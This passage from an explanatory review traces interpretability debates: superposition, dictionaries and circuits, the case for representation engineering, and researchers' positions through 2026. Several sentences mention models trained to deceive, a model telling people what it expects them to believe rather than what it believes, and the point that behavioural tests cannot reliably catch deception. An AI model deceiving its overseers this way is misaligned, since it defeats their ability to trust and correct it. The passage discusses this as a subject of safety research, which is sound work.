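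Checking explanations is also hard, whether or not features overlap. Heap and colleagues showed that a dictionary can score well even if the network has not learned the dictionary's features. Casper points to a similar problem with circuits. In 2020, Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights and made them perform a task only by deleting connections. A small part of a network may therefore perform a task in isolation even if the whole network does not use that part for the task. The second test by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, which removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the network, partly guards against this.

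Broad reviews of the field do not put superposition above these problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. Shi and colleagues summarise its list of problems as covering methods, applications and the technology's place in society, with the limits of dictionary learning as one part of methods. Barez and colleagues discuss open problems under seven headings, which include evaluation, scalability and whether an interpretation matches what is really in the model, but none is devoted to superposition.

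People who consider superposition important can accept much of this. They argued partly that it should be resolved first, because a connection between two units is hard to interpret when each has several meanings. Olah also hoped that separating overlapping features would reveal families of related ones, which would reduce the number of interactions to study. The results on neurons weaken the argument for resolving superposition first, because Aryaman Arora and colleagues could trace and change some connections without a dictionary. But the large number of connections they found suggests that better units would still help.

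### Whether full understanding is the right goal

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining networks from their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain decisions neuron by neuron. A modern model's weights take up around a terabyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be about a billion times shorter. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

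Instead, they recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty and changes those patterns directly. As evidence, they note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organisation. They also cite a series of interpretability methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed.

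The argument about length works best against the idea of a single short explanation of everything a model does. A description as long as an encyclopaedia could still be useful if people or software can look up the relevant part. Particular behaviours can also have short explanations, as the 12-node quotation-mark circuit showed. But the objection about unusual cases stands, because a circuit found on ordinary inputs may not cover them. The historical evidence is mixed. Saliency maps, one of the methods on the list, highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision and are not meant to explain a network's internal steps. Representation engineering also relies on directions in activation space, so it keeps a central idea of the superposition hypothesis while giving up the goal of a complete list of features.

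Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had defended the ambitious aim in an essay the month before. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He argued that better interpretability could help set limits on the errors a model might make, and that some uses, such as mortgage decisions, legally require explanations. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah suggested that understanding networks may be very hard but not impossible, and complained that people tend to treat it as either trivial or hopeless.

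The Google DeepMind team was more pragmatic. They doubted that a model has one true set of concepts to find, but thought a rough description might be enough to debug a strange failure or detect deception. They proposed judging methods by whether they help with tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and comparing those methods with strong alternatives. The team planned to compare models before and after further training, and to study models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

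Marks agreed that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. Marks also realised that many others had valued dictionaries as a step towards a complete list of features, and thought the disappointing results should matter more to them. But Marks saw a problem that interpretability might help with and ordinary classifiers cannot easily solve. A model might tell people what it believes is correct or what it expects them to believe is correct, and examples in which the two differ may be hard to collect. Researchers would not need such examples if they could identify the two mechanisms inside the model.

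In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues tested a simpler version of this. They stopped gender from influencing a classifier of people's professions by disabling the dictionary units that seemed to represent gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. A member of the Google DeepMind team doubted that the problem would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

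### Current positions

By 2026, researchers disagreed less about whether superposition exists than about how much depends on resolving it:

| Who | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's team | March 2025 | Gives dictionary learning less priority but keeps it for exploring unexplained behaviour |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Wants more work on understanding models from the inside |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | May 2025 | Would scale down mechanistic work and study whole representations |
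| Aryaman Arora and colleagues | 2026 | Would exhaust the neuron basis before relying on learned dictionaries |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | May 2026 | Consider dictionaries useful for research, though less practical than prompting |
| Barez and colleagues | 2026 | Find it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures |

Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* in August 2025 that the field was making rapid technical progress and had a growing number of successes, but that reactions from outside it ranged from scepticism to dismissal. Barez and colleagues now list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, which also include studying how models develop during training and having models interpret themselves. They also note that testing a model's behaviour is not a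 reliable safeguard against deception. This problem led Elhage and colleagues to look for a complete list of features.
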